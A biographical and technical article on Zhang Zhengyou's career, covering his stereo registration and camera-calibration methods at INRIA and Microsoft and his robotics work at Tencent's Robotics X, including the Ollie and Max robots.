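# Zhang Zhengyou: a career from INRIA and Microsoft Research to chief scientist at Tencent

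## Studies in China and France and research at INRIA, 1985 to 1998

Zhang Zhengyou, who publishes in English as Zhengyou Zhang, is a researcher in computer vision, the field concerned with extracting information from images. He is chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Tencent and director of Robotics X, its robotics laboratory in Shenzhen. He also heads the Futian Laboratory, a provincial laboratory for embodied AI (AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a body, usually a robot), which Tencent set up with the IDEA research institute, according to 凤凰网科技's *前优必选联席CTO廖洪涛入职腾讯* (2026). He is best known among researchers for a camera calibration method he devised just after the years this section covers.

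Zhang's curriculum vitae lists a bachelor's degree in electronic engineering from Zhejiang University in June 1985, a diploma in French from a Shanghai language institute in May 1986 and a master's degree in computer science from the University of Nancy in July 1987. His master's thesis used an expert system, a program built on explicit rules, to decode speech into phonetic units. In September 1987 he joined INRIA, the French national research institute for computer science and control, as an assistant researcher. He received his doctorate from the University of Paris XI in October 1990 with a thesis on analysing motion from sequences of stereo images. His adviser, Olivier Faugeras, "brought me into the computer-vision field", Zhang told Knies in *Zhengyou Zhang*, a 2014 Microsoft Research post.

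Zhang became a senior research scientist at INRIA in October 1991 and received his habilitation, the French qualification for supervising doctorates, in November 1994. From December 1996 to December 1997 he was an invited researcher at ATR, a telecommunications research institute in Japan. GRASP (2014), the robotics laboratory of the University of Pennsylvania, describes the stay as a sabbatical in Kyoto. He left INRIA for Microsoft in March 1998. In France he supervised a doctoral student who used stereo vision to steer a mobile robot. He also supervised a research engineer who built elevation maps from stereo images under a grant from the French space agency and later studied stereo vision for use at a nuclear site.

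### The geometry of one camera and two

A robot that navigates by sight has to locate itself, the obstacles and the free space in three dimensions, but a camera records only two. Researchers describe how a camera forms an image with the pinhole model, in which every ray of light passes through a single point, the optical centre, on its way to a flat image. If the focal length is 800 pixels, a point 4 metres ahead and 1 metre to the right appears 800 × 1/4 = 200 pixels to the right of the image centre. A point 8 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right appears at the same pixel. The image gives a point's direction but not its distance, which is why Zhang (2016), in *Camera Calibration*, calls recovering 3D measurements from images a very challenging task.

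In matrix form the model is one line:

s·m = A [R t] M

Here M is a point in space, m is its pixel position (each with a 1 appended), and s is a scale factor. R and t are the extrinsic parameters, the rotation and shift that convert scene coordinates to camera coordinates. The matrix A holds the five intrinsic parameters, which describe the camera itself. These are the focal length in pixels along each of the two image axes, the two coordinates of the image centre, and the skew, which allows for pixel axes that are not quite perpendicular.

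Stereo vision recovers the missing distance from a second view. If the two cameras' parameters are known and both cameras see the same point, the point lies where their rays cross, which is easy to calculate. It is hard to decide which pixel in the second image shows the same point as a given pixel in the first. In *A Robust Technique for Matching Two Uncalibrated Images*, Zhang, Deriche and colleagues (1994) described this as one of the field's bottlenecks, even after fifteen years of effort.

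Geometry offers some help. A point in the first image and the two optical centres together define a plane, and that plane cuts the second image in a line, the epipolar line. The matching point has to lie somewhere on it, so a search over the whole image shrinks to a search along one line. This relation between two views is their epipolar geometry. A 3 × 3 matrix F, the fundamental matrix, expresses it for every pair of matching points m₁ and m₂ at once:

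m₂ᵀ F m₁ = 0

The fundamental matrix F combines the intrinsic parameters of both cameras with the motion between them. It has nine entries but only seven degrees of freedom, because its overall scale has no effect and its determinant must be zero.

### Registration by iterative point matching

A robot with a stereo rig gets a new set of 3D points at every stop. To join these sets into one map, it must find the rotation and shift that align one set with the next, a task called registration. The wheels and inertial sensors give an estimate that is too rough for a map. Zhang (1992), in *Iterative Point Matching for Registration of Free-Form Curves*, an INRIA report from March of that year, started from this estimate and refined it using curves of any shape, stored as chains of points.

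Each round of the algorithm pairs every point of the first set with the nearest point of the second and discards the pairs that look wrong. It then computes, in closed form, the rotation and shift that minimise the sum of squared distances between the remaining paired points, and moves the first set accordingly. One round is not enough because nearest neighbours are often not true counterparts at first, but each round tends to bring the sets closer and so improve the next pairing. The algorithm stops when the estimate changes by less than 1 per cent.

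Most of the originality is in the second step, where Zhang derived the threshold from the distances themselves. Let μ be their mean, σ their standard deviation and D the average spacing of neighbouring points in the second set. When μ is below D, the fit is already good, and the algorithm keeps every pair closer than μ + 3σ. The threshold drops to μ + 2σ when μ is between D and 3D, and to μ + σ when it is between 3D and 6D. When μ is higher still, the fit is bad, and the algorithm uses the median distance as the threshold, which discards about half of the pairs. A separate check removes pairs whose curves run in directions more than 60 degrees apart.

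A small example on a line shows why discarding distant matches matters. The reference points are at 0, 10 and 20, and the observed points are at 1, 11 and 21, with a stray at 60. The nearest-neighbour offsets are 1, 1, 1 and 40, which average 10.75. Moving the observed points back by that much would put the second one at 0.25, next to the wrong reference point, and the next round would pair the two. Without the stray, the average is 1, the true shift. The example only illustrates the principle, because one stray among four points inflates σ so much that a cutoff of μ + 2σ, about 44.5, would keep it, though the median cut would exclude it. A single stray among hundreds of points would inflate σ far less.

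Zhang tested the method on synthetic curves of 200 points each, turned by about 17 degrees and shifted relative to one another. In the case he described in most detail, the first round found 200 pairs, many of them false, and kept 100. After 15 rounds the rotation error was 1.6 per cent and the shift error 4.6 per cent. Heavier noise reduced accuracy, especially in rotation. With four times the noise, the average errors over ten runs were about 14 per cent for rotation and 6 per cent for shift. In a test on real data, a vehicle with three cameras recorded a chair about 3 metres away, moved by roughly 4 degrees and 100 millimetres, and recorded it again. After 12 rounds the algorithm converged on a motion of 3.8 degrees and 101 millimetres. It took 32.5 seconds on a workstation of the time, or 10.5 seconds when the early rounds used only every fifth point. The agreement is encouraging, though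 Zhang gave the true displacement only approximately, and one scene is weak evidence for a claim about robots in general.

Zhang acknowledged that the method finds the nearest good fit, which may not be the best one. With a repeating pattern such as a fence, a starting error of more than half the spacing between posts makes it match the wrong post. For large motions, he proposed first running a coarser global method, or trying many starting positions and keeping the best result.

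Besl and McKay (1992), in *A method for registration of 3-D shapes*, had published the same loop of nearest-point matching and least-squares motion in February, a month before Zhang's report. They worked at General Motors and named it the iterative closest point algorithm, or ICP. Zhang described his own version as "independent and much improved". It was an improvement for navigation, where two views from a moving robot overlap only in part. Besl and McKay paired every point, so one set had to be wholly contained in the other. That requirement did little harm in one of their main applications, comparing a measured part with its ideal model before inspection. Unlike Zhang in March 1992, they handled surfaces as well as curves and showed that the mean-square distance falls in every round until it reaches a local minimum. That guarantee does not carry over to a method that changes its set of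 pairs as it goes.

Chen and Medioni, also in 1992, measured the distance from a point to the plane tangent to the other surface, whereas Besl and McKay measured it to the nearest point. With the point-to-plane distance, two nearly flat patches can slide along each other into place because each sample is not tied to its current nearest point. This suits dense scans of surfaces, but a thin curve in space has no single tangent plane, so the method would not have suited Zhang's first data. A Princeton University course bibliography lists Besl and McKay's article as the original ICP paper and credits Chen and Medioni with the point-to-plane distance.

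Zhang's journal version, *Iterative point matching for registration of free-form curves and surfaces*, cites both. He submitted it in June 1992, and it appeared in October 1994. This version covers dense surface maps as well as curves. He called the method heuristic and stressed that its treatment of outliers lets it match part of one set to part of another. By April 2024, the publisher's page showed 1,709 citations.

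### Matching two images from unknown cameras

Zhang's work on registration had assumed a calibrated stereo rig. He dropped that assumption in a paper with Rachid Deriche, Faugeras and Quang-Tuan Luong, which appeared as an INRIA report in May 1994 and as a journal article in October 1995. Their method starts from two images of one scene, with no information about the cameras or the motion between them. Epipolar lines would reveal false matches between the images, but computing those lines requires correct matches. Eight matches are enough to determine the fundamental matrix F, which defines the lines, but with 100 points in each image an exhaustive search would involve about 10³² combinations.

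Zhang and colleagues avoided this circularity by starting with matches that were merely plausible. A corner detector picks out distinctive points, and the program compares the 15 × 15 pixel patch around each with patches in the other image. A point may have several candidate matches. The program chooses among them by checking the surrounding matches, since a true match usually has others near it whose relative positions agree in both images. It accepts only candidates with strong support and no similarly supported alternative, then repeats the process with the rest.

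Patch comparison and similar rules of thumb usually give around 20 per cent false matches, and sometimes 40. The neighbourhood test removes many of these but rarely all, so the next stage needs robust estimation, which fits a model without letting a few grossly wrong data points (outliers) spoil the result. Ordinary least squares is unsuitable because one enormous error can dominate the sum, so the team used the least median of squares. The program draws eight matches at random, computes F from them and measures how far all the matches lie from their epipolar lines. It records the median of the squared distances, repeats the draw many times and keeps the F with the smallest median. The size of the errors in the worse half does not affect the median, so the method can in theory tolerate outliers in up to half of the data.

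If 40 per cent of the matches are false, the probability that all eight in a draw are correct is 0.6⁸, or about 1.7 per cent. The program therefore needs 272 draws for a 99 per cent chance of at least one with no false matches. It spreads each draw across the image, because eight points close together give an unstable answer. After the draws, it rejects every match too far from its line, recomputes F from the rest, and searches along the new lines for further matches.

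The team tried the program on two dozen image pairs and reported six in detail. The figures below are average distances in pixels between a point and its epipolar line, before and after outlier rejection.

| Scene | Matches | False among them | Rejected as outliers | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bust | 97 | 0 | 11 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Road | 52 | 7 | 5 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| Valley | 248 | 4 | 15 | 3.8 | 0.7 |
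| Rotation | 102 | 11 | 15 | 9.2 | 0.5 |
| Trunk | 127 | 20 | 22 | 13.0 | 1.2 |
| Ray-traced scene | 248 | 19 | 31 | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The valley pair, two views of rocks, is the strongest argument for robust methods, because four false matches out of 248 were enough to make the epipolar geometry completely wrong. The falling distances are weaker evidence than they seem, since removing the worst-fitting points lowers the average anyway. The ray-traced pair is better evidence. A computer had generated both images, so the team could compare its estimate with the true F, and every entry was within about 2 per cent. The result for that pair also depended heavily on the earlier stages. Patch comparison alone produced more than half false matches, too many for the median to be reliable, and the neighbourhood test reduced the share to 19 in 248.

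In the road pair, the program missed four false matches on a lane marking because the mismatched points lay almost exactly on their epipolar lines, and its test measured only distance from the line. Such errors barely change F but would put points at the wrong depth in a 3D reconstruction. The team also warned that the calculation becomes unstable when all the points lie near a single plane, in which case a homography, a simpler mapping between the images, describes the scene better.

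After Zhang had left France, the IEEE, the international engineering society, made him a fellow "for contributions to robust computer vision techniques". Knies gives the year as 2004 and Zhang's curriculum vitae gives 2005, probably because the society announces its fellows late in one year for the next. Zhang told Knies that he had done most of the work behind the honour at INRIA, citing epipolar geometry, point-cloud registration, fast stereo matching and camera calibration. He published on calibration in France, but the method now named after him dates from his first year at Microsoft.

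## Twenty years at Microsoft Research, 1998 to 2018

Zhang worked at Microsoft Research in Redmond from March 1998 until he left for Tencent in 2018. Soon after arriving, he wrote a research plan called "Desktop Vision". He expected every desktop computer to have a camera one day, and he wanted the computer to perceive the room in 3D and recognise its user's mood. In one of his examples, a shopper builds a 3D model of a house and tries out furniture in it before buying. Zhang recalled in a 2016 retrospective that calibration became his first project because a computer must know its camera's parameters to do such things well.

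### Calibrating a camera with a printed pattern

Camera calibration means estimating a camera's parameters so that a computer can turn pixels into directions and measurements in space. In 1998 the dependable method was to photograph an object whose 3D shape was known very precisely, usually two or three planes at right angles or a single plane moved by an exact distance between shots. In *A Flexible New Technique for Camera Calibration*, Zhang (1998) objected that this equipment was expensive and required an elaborate setup, which ruled it out for the ordinary computer users he had in mind. The alternative, self-calibration, needed no special object and instead compared images of a rigid scene taken by a moving camera. Zhang considered it immature because it had so many unknowns to estimate that the results were not always reliable.

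His method lies between the two. The user prints a pattern of squares, sticks it to something flat, such as a hard book cover, and photographs it at several angles. The user can move either the pattern or the camera by hand and doesn't have to measure the movement. The program needs only the positions of the squares' corners on the paper.

It first finds those corners in each image. Because the board is flat, the scene's coordinate axes can lie along it, so that every corner has a depth coordinate of zero. The third column of the rotation matrix R then has no effect, and the pinhole equation shrinks to a homography, a 3 × 3 matrix H that maps positions on the board to pixels:

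H = [h₁ h₂ h₃] = λ K [r₁ r₂ t]

K is the matrix of intrinsic parameters, written as A in the pinhole equation but as K by most later authors. The vectors r₁ and r₂ are the first two columns of R, t is the shift, and λ is an unknown scale. Four corners are enough to compute H, and more corners reduce the effect of noise.

The camera's parameters come from a simple fact about r₁ and r₂. They are the directions of the board's two edges as seen from the camera, so they have equal length and meet at a right angle. With ω = K⁻ᵀK⁻¹, those two properties become two equations:

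h₁ᵀ ω h₂ = 0

h₁ᵀ ω h₁ = h₂ᵀ ω h₂

A homography has eight degrees of freedom, and the position and orientation of the board account for six, so each view gives two constraints on the camera's intrinsic parameters. The matrix ω is symmetric and its overall scale does not matter, so it has five unknowns, the same as the number of intrinsic parameters. Three views therefore give enough equations, or two if the user assumes that the pixel axes are perpendicular. The equations are linear in the entries of ω, so the program can solve them without a starting guess and then compute K and the position of the board in each view.

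As an example, take a camera with square pixels and a known image centre, and measure pixel positions from that centre. Only the focal length f is unknown, and ω is a diagonal matrix with entries 1/f², 1/f² and 1. If the board tilts 30 degrees about the vertical axis, the program might find h₁ = (692.8, 0, −0.5) and h₂ = (0, 800, 0). The first equation holds for any f. The second becomes 692.8²/f² + 0.5² = 800²/f², and so

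f² = (800² − 692.8²) / 0.5²

which gives f = 800 pixels. Multiplying h₁ and h₂ by the same number would not change the answer, which is why the unknown scale λ does no harm.

If the board faces the camera squarely, h₁ is (800, 0, 0) and the formula gives 0/0. This happens because a board twice as far away, seen through a lens with twice the focal length, produces the same image. Tilting the board brings one side closer than the other, and the resulting perspective depends on the focal length. The board must also turn between shots. Zhang proved that a second view with the board parallel to its first position adds no new constraint.

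The direct solution ignores lens distortion and minimises an algebraic quantity with no physical meaning. Real lenses bend straight lines, mostly by shifting points towards or away from the image centre. Zhang described this shift with two coefficients, k₁ and k₂. A point at distance ρ from the centre moves to distance ρ(1 + k₁ρ² + k₂ρ⁴). In the last step, the program adjusts all the parameters together, including the lens coefficients and every board position, to minimise the sum of squared distances between the detected corners and their predicted positions. This search usually takes three to five rounds.

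### How well the method worked

Zhang first tested the method on a simulated camera with 512 × 512 pixels, looking at a board with 140 corners. With three views and a typical error of half a pixel in each corner, which he considered worse than normal, the estimated focal lengths were within 0.3 per cent of the true values and the image centre was within about a pixel. When the board was tilted by only 5 degrees, 40 per cent of the trials failed. The best results came at around 45 degrees, but the simulation favoured steep angles because it ignored the difficulty of locating corners on a strongly foreshortened board.

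For the real test he took five pictures of a 17-centimetre pattern with an off-the-shelf camera. The table gives the horizontal focal length, in pixels, that he obtained from the first two, three, four and five pictures. The residual is the root-mean-square distance between detected and predicted corners after refinement.

| Pictures | Direct solution | After refinement | Standard deviation | Residual |
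|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 825.6 | 830.5 | 4.7 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 917.7 | 830.8 | 2.1 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 876.6 | 831.8 | 1.6 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 877.2 | 832.5 | 1.4 | 0.34 |

The refined values agree to within 2 pixels, while the direct ones differ by up to 92. The direct solution also led to the wrong kind of distortion, with lines bowing inwards where the real lens bowed them outwards. The last step, refinement, corrected this error and is indispensable for a lens like this one.

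The residual is smallest with two pictures, where the uncertainty is greatest, because a model fits a small set of data more easily. A low residual is therefore weak evidence of an accurate calibration. *Robust Camera-to-Mocap Calibration and Verification for Large-Scale Multi-Camera Data Capture* (2026), a paper on aligning cameras with motion-capture systems, makes the same objection, that this common measure of quality comes from the same images that produced the calibration.

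To check the calibration another way, Zhang photographed a tea tin twice with the calibrated camera, matched 16 points by hand and reconstructed two of its sides. The angle between the reconstructed sides was 94.7 degrees, while the real sides were almost perpendicular. He had no exact measurement of the real angle, and the hand-picked points could account for part of the error, so the check shows only that the calibration was usable.

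A home-made board may not be flat, so Zhang also simulated bent ones. Bending reduced accuracy more than random printing errors did, but he judged the results still usable if the bend stayed below about 3 per cent of the board's size, or 7.5 millimetres on a 25-centimetre board. The journal version of *A Flexible New Technique for Camera Calibration*, published in November 2000, includes another test with an ordinary laser print on cardboard. Five close pictures and five distant ones gave consistent values for everything except the lens distortion. In the distant pictures, the pattern filled only the middle of the frame, where the lens causes little distortion. Zhang recommended using the pattern in four or five different orientations.

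Sturm and Maybank (1999), at the University of Reading, also derived the two equations in *On Plane-Based Camera Calibration*, and Zhang credited them in his journal article with "independent but similar work". They assumed perpendicular pixel axes and worked out every arrangement of one or two boards in which some parameter cannot be determined. For example, a board parallel to the image gives the proportions of a pixel but not the focal length, in line with the 0/0 above. In their own simulations of a single view, with the image centre known and the board tilted between 30 and 70 degrees, the error in focal length was below 1 per cent. Their algorithm could also handle a zoom lens whose focal length changed between views, whereas Zhang's assumed a fixed focal length.

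Zhang acknowledged that David Liebowitz and Andrew Zisserman had used the same constraint in another form in June 1998, without reporting calibration experiments. His claim to the method that bears his name therefore rests less on the equations than on the complete procedure, including its lens model and tests. He also made the method easy to adopt by offering his software online. The project page, Microsoft Research's *A Flexible New Technique for Camera Calibration* (1999), provides the five pictures, the corner coordinates and the results, so others can check their own programs against his.

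### Use of the method today

Many people have used Zhang's method through OpenCV, a free computer-vision library, without reading his paper. The library's calibration function uses an algorithm that draws on Zhang's 2000 article and a toolbox by Bouguet, according to *cv.calibrateCamera*, a help page for a MATLAB version of the function. OpenCV's current manual says the function uses a newer optimisation routine by default but still works from several views of a known pattern, typically a chessboard.

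The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) presents Zhang's method as the classic approach to calibration. *Metric Surface Reconstruction of Neurosurgical Scenes from Monocular Operating Microscope Images* (2026) uses it to calibrate the camera of a surgical microscope with a chessboard of 2-millimetre squares.

Zhang wrote in 2016 that his calibration algorithm could well be the most widely used. He counted 10,515 citations of its conference and journal papers by February of that year. He also wrote that one version had calibrated the vision system of NASA's Mars rover, and that another had corrected drift in Microsoft's Kinect sensors and saved several hundred million dollars in potential product returns. He gave no calculation for the savings. His claim of wide use is easier to accept, given the citations and the inclusion of chessboard calibration in OpenCV.

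Zhang's method still has the drawback of needing many views. *High-precision visual navigation device calibration method based on collimator* (2025) describes how to calibrate a camera from a single image using a collimator, an optical instrument that produces parallel light. The results differed little from those of Zhang's method, which required the board to appear in many poses across the whole field of view. After developing his method, Zhang reduced the equipment further, showing in a book chapter that a camera can be calibrated from a set of points on a line that turns about a fixed point, such as a string of balls hanging from the ceiling.

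### Speech, video meetings and gestures

Microsoft promoted Zhang to principal researcher in August 1999 and to research manager in January 2003. By then his research interests were changing. He told Knies he had gradually realised that computer vision alone could not make interaction between people and computers natural, and that he also needed to understand speech. Anoop Gupta, then his manager, encouraged him to lead other researchers. Dan Ling, a vice president of Microsoft Research, and Xuedong Huang, who ran the company's speech platforms, urged him to take up speech-signal processing, which he called "a completely new field for me".

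Zhang applied both skills to video meetings. People on a video call look at the screen instead of the camera, so they appear to avoid each other's eyes. Zhang and Ruigang Yang, a summer intern in 2001, used stereo vision to correct their gaze, and published the work in 2004. In a room with several participants, the system also has to select whom to show. Zhang and his colleagues published one method in 2008 for locating a voice with an array of microphones, and another that combined several kinds of signal to detect the speaker in meeting videos. He also worked with Li-wei He on capturing whiteboards with a camera for people at other sites. This problem is similar to calibration because a homography relates an oblique photograph of a flat board to a view from straight ahead.

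Zhang's curriculum vitae lists eight Microsoft "Ship-It" awards for products released between 2004 and 2015. They include RoundTable, a camera and microphone unit for meeting rooms (2007), and Kinect, the depth-sensing camera for the Xbox games console (2010). Others are two versions of the business calling and messaging program Lync (2010 and 2013) and Office Lens, a phone app for photographing documents and whiteboards (2015). Such awards are a poor measure of how much one person contributed to a product. There is more direct evidence of his involvement with RoundTable, because in 2007 he and a colleague supervised an intern whose project was to improve its speaker detection.

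Parts of the original Desktop Vision plan also survived. Zhang's system for modelling faces in 3D featured in a live demonstration during Bill Gates's keynote at the 2001 Xbox launch. Work on recognising emotions went into Project Oxford, a set of Microsoft services for software developers.

Kinect made it practical to control a computer with hand movements because it measured the distance to each point in view. But a hand is small in the resulting image, and its outline is noisy. Zhang and three co-authors addressed this in a paper on gesture recognition in August 2013. Their central idea was to compare two hands by their fingers. They adapted the earth mover's distance, which treats one shape as piles of earth and another as holes, and measures the least work needed to fill the holes, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by the distance it travels.

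In a simplified example, each finger is a pile of size 1 and its position is an angle around the palm. The distance between a hand with fingers at 40 and 70 degrees and a stored gesture with fingers at 45 and 75 degrees is 5 + 5 = 10. The distance to a gesture with fingers at 40 and 100 degrees is 0 + 30 = 30, so the program chooses the first gesture. Small errors in a finger's position add only a little to the distance, whereas a finger in a clearly different place adds a lot. The paper won the 2016 best paper award of *IEEE Transactions on Multimedia*, the journal that published it.

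### A journal on learning machines and the honours of 2013

Zhang was also interested in autonomous mental development, the study of how machines might acquire abilities gradually through experience, as children do. He joined the IEEE's technical committee on the subject in 2004 and chaired it from 2006 to 2009. In 2007 he co-edited a special issue on it for a journal of humanoid robotics. He then became founding editor-in-chief of *IEEE Transactions on Autonomous Mental Development*, established in 2009, and ran it until 2014. In his first editorial he described it as an interdisciplinary journal for natural and artificial intelligence. His own papers in those years dealt mostly with faces, meetings and human activity, but he was interested in robots that learn well before he directed a robotics laboratory.

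Zhang received two honours within about a week in December 2013. The first was the Helmholtz Prize, which an IEEE committee awarded for the first time that year at the International Conference on Computer Vision in Sydney. It goes to papers at least ten years old that still influence the field (Microsoft Research, 2013, *Two from Microsoft Research Win Helmholtz Recognition*). Zhang won it as sole author of "Flexible Camera Calibration by Viewing a Plane from Unknown Orientations", the 1999 conference version of his method. His curriculum vitae gives the citation as "for the paper on camera calibration published at ICCV 1999".

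The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for computer scientists, then elected him a fellow "for contributions to computer vision and multimedia". Zhang told Knies that calibration had contributed to the fellowship, but he believed the award mostly recognised the multimedia work he and his collaborators had done at Microsoft.

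## Founding Robotics X at Tencent, 2018 to 2024

Tencent announced a robotics laboratory in Shenzhen on 15 March 2018. Yao Xing, a vice president, told a company forum that Tencent would appoint the laboratory's head in the following months. According to Zhao, in *Tencent Establishes Robotics X Lab, Mapping out Plan for Tencent AI Lab*, the Chinese news service NetEase reported the same day that Zhang had resigned from Microsoft and was likely to join the laboratory.

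The plans were still vague. According to TechNode's *Tencent launches Robotics X to prop up its AI and robotics* (2018), Yao had said that robotics could cover anything from glasses to humanoids, and nobody outside the company knew the laboratory's main focus. MIT Technology Review's *Tencent is putting a robot research lab in China's manufacturing heartland* noted that robotics appealed to a company built on social networking and games partly because work with real objects could feed back into AI research on vision and language.

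Zhang set up Robotics X in early 2018, according to Zheng's *Humanoid Robot Sector Awaits Its 'iPhone Moment,' Tencent Executive Says*, which is based on a July 2025 interview. The exact date of his appointment as director is unclear. He later also took over Tencent AI Lab, a group of more than 250 researchers and engineers. TechNode (2019) reported that the lab's previous head, Zhang Tong, left around the end of 2018 and that Tencent did not name a successor at the time. The October 2019 programme of ICMI, a conference on multimodal interaction, listed Zhang Zhengyou as director of both laboratories, so he probably took over the AI Lab that year.

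Tencent also made Zhang its first scientist at grade 17, the top of its technical ranks. Only a handful of its tens of thousands of engineers had reached grade 15 or above. The company's announcement, Tencent Tech's *Tencent's First T17 Scientist*, appears to date from between late 2020 and mid-2021, since it covers events of 2020 but doesn't mention Ollie, a robot unveiled in 2021. Zhang was chief scientist by May 2023, when a Greater Bay Area Science Forum profile listed him with that title.

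### The agenda and the first machines

Zhang's 2019 keynote was about how people and robots would interact once they lived side by side. In 2020 he proposed a much wider programme for both laboratories, the "Integrated Physical-Digital World", which combined AI with virtual and augmented reality, connected devices and the internet. Its research directions were the virtualisation of reality, virtual reality, a holographic internet and intelligent agents. The framework could cover almost anything the two laboratories did, from a Go-playing program to an AI system for agriculture. The robots are a better guide to what Robotics X pursued, which was mainly balance, agile movement and touch.

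The laboratory built its own machines at first. Zhang told Zheng that in 2018 it was "almost impossible" to find manufacturers of humanoid hardware, so his team had to develop hardware and software together. This explains only part of the decision, because the laboratory's early robots were not humanoids, but he also said that robot dogs, tactile sensors and dexterous hands had become available since the second half of 2023.

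One of the first robots was Jamoca, a quadruped that could walk, trot, jump and cross raised posts modelled on those used in martial-arts training. The laboratory also built a self-balancing wheeled robot in this period, and later built Max, another quadruped, and Ollie, which stands on two wheeled legs.

### How Ollie balances

Ollie weighs about 15 kilograms and can raise its body from 0.33 to 0.7 metres by extending its legs. It has four motors at the hips, two on the wheels and two on a tail. Each leg is a loop of five linked bars, so the hip motors can move the wheel in two directions without a motor at the knee. The tail helps the robot flip and can serve as a third leg. Tencent reported that Ollie could jump onto a 40-centimetre step and leap 60 centimetres into the air.

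A robot on two wheels balances much as a person balances a broom on one hand. If its centre of mass moves ahead of the axle, gravity tips the body forward, and the wheels must drive forward to get back underneath. Near the upright position, a controller can calculate the torque τ for the wheels from the forward lean θ, the rate of lean θ̇ and the rolling speed v:

τ = k₁θ + k₂θ̇ + k₃v + L

With Ollie at a height of 0.5 metres, one set of experiments gave k₁, k₂ and k₃ values of about 81, 27 and 11. The speed term is positive, so a robot that is rolling forward has to speed up before it can stop. The extra push carries the wheels ahead of the body, the body leans back, and the lean term then brakes the wheels.

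The constant L corrects for a misplaced centre of mass. Parts never weigh exactly what they do in the model, so the robot is slightly off balance and rolls away even when its sensors register it as upright. In the same experiments, L was −1.78. Dividing 1.78 by the unrounded k₁, 80.9, gives a correction of 0.022 radians, or about 1.3 degrees.

Shuai Wang and eight co-authors, including Zhang, presented the first Ollie paper at a robotics conference in 2021. The weighted sum above is accurate only for small leans, so they used a nonlinear controller that works for larger ones. Ackerman (2021) wrote in *Tencent's New Wheeled Robot Flicks Its Tail To Do Backflips* that the robot stayed steady through jumps and one-legged movements, although the control system treated the tail as fixed. Ackerman was less impressed by the suggested use, delivering coffee, which many less interesting robots could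 do.

That controller depended on a model of the robot. Zhang also co-authored two papers in which Ollie learned its controller's weights from its own measurements: *Learning-Based Balance Control of Wheel-Legged Robots* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) and *An Adaptive Approach to Whole-Body Balance Control of Wheel-Bipedal Robot Ollie* (Jingfan Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The robot balanced, but it could not stand still without manual adjustment.

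Jingfan Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive optimal output regulation for wheel-legged robot Ollie*, solved that problem by having the robot learn L as well. An operator first drives Ollie back and forth for 6 seconds under a rough controller, while the program adds rapid variations to the torque to show how the robot responds. From these data the program estimates the long-run cost of the current weights:

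cost = ∫ (900θ² + 400θ̇² + 150v² + τ²) dt

It then computes weights with a lower cost and repeats the calculation on the same data until the weights stop changing, which took 16 to 21 rounds. The method is related to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal. It needs so little data that training can be done on the real robot, without a simulator.

The team tested the new controller at two heights, with an off-centre load of 3.5 kilograms on the 11-kilogram body, and on a slope. The program had no information about the load or the slope. At the lowest height, Ollie rolled steadily forward for 2 seconds under the starting controller, then braked and stayed almost still for the next 6 seconds under the new one. The load moved the balance point to about 4 degrees, calculated by the same division as before. The team also laid a bottle on its side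 on top of the robot. The bottle fell off within 2 seconds under the starting controller, but the new controller brought it to the middle.

These comparisons make the method look somewhat better than it is. The starting weights (74, 26 and 10) were already close to those learned at 0.5 metres (81, 27 and 11), so most of the improvement probably came from L, which an engineer could set by hand for any one condition. But learning lets the robot find a new value in seconds when the load or the ground changes. The method does not yet handle disturbances that keep changing.

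In the bottle test, Ollie located the bottle with a flexible tactile sensor that Zhang had helped develop as one of many co-authors. Tencent had presented the robot's sense of touch in September 2022, according to *Tencent's robot Ollie has tactile sensing abilities* (Zhang Yu, 2022).

Zhang was not the first author of any of these balance papers, and the 2023 paper only thanks him for suggestions and discussions. Yu Zheng, a co-author of all four, joined the laboratory in 2018 as head of its control centre and had moved to the humanoid robot maker UBTech by September 2024, according to Huanqiu's *前腾讯Robotics X控制中心负责人郑宇加入优必选* (2024). *Whleaper* (2025), a paper by researchers elsewhere on another wheeled biped, cites three of the Ollie papers.

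### Max and the Labrador

In *Lifelike Agility and Play in Quadrupedal Robots using Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Zhu and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to control the whole body of a four-legged robot, whereas Ollie's controller had learned only a few numbers. The robot, Max, weighed 14 kilograms and had three motors in each leg. They wanted Max to move like an animal and reuse those movements in new tasks, so they started with the movements of a dog.

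A trainer led a Labrador through walking, running, jumping and sitting while a motion-capture system recorded the dog at 120 frames per second. The team collected about half an hour of movement, plus 9 minutes on a small staircase. The dog's proportions differ from those of the robot, Max, so the team matched key points such as the shoulders and toes and calculated the joint angles that would put Max in the equivalent pose.

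They then trained three networks in turn, each controlling the one below it.

| Network | What it receives | What it produces | What it learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive | Max's own joint positions and motion, and a movement code | Joint movements | Imitating the Labrador |
| Environmental | Also the terrain and a commanded direction and speed | A movement code | Crossing obstacles |
| Strategic | Also its role in a game, the opponent and the flag | A direction and speed | Playing against earlier versions of itself |

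The movement codes come from a generative model adapted from a type used to produce images. In the first stage, an encoder converts the dog's motion over the next second into a list of numbers. The program replaces this list with the nearest entry in a fixed set of codes, and a decoder turns that code and the robot's current state into joint movements 50 times a second. Reinforcement learning rewards the system for staying close to the recorded motion.

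Jumping was rarer than walking in the recordings and harder to copy, so the program trained on the difficult clips more often. It chose each clip with a probability proportional to (1 − R)^α, where R is the clip's current score between 0 and 1. If α is 1, a jump with a score of 0.5 is chosen five times as often as a walk with a score of 0.9.

In the second stage, the team discarded the encoder and froze the codes and the decoder. A new network chose the codes, using a map of the ground and the distances to nearby objects. The team trained separate versions for flat ground, stairs, low gaps, hurdles and blocks, then compressed them into one. For the hardest obstacles, the program rewarded speed only after the robot had got through. Networks that started without the dog-trained decoder learned slowly or failed, which is good evidence that the first stage was useful.

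All this training took place in simulation. To prepare the networks for a real robot, the team randomly varied the friction and motor strength and occasionally shoved the simulated robot. They also put invisible cylinders along the edges of obstacles, which taught the robot to step well clear of them. They then ran the networks on Max without further training.

The real Max climbed five steps, the first 18 centimetres high and the others 13, and crept under a pole 25 centimetres above the floor. It jumped hurdles of 10 and 15 centimetres and ran over four blocks up to 25 centimetres high. None of the dog recordings included creeping or jumping over obstacles. In separate tests of the pole, stairs and hurdle, Han and colleagues varied the height and speed, made ten attempts at each setting and reported high success rates.

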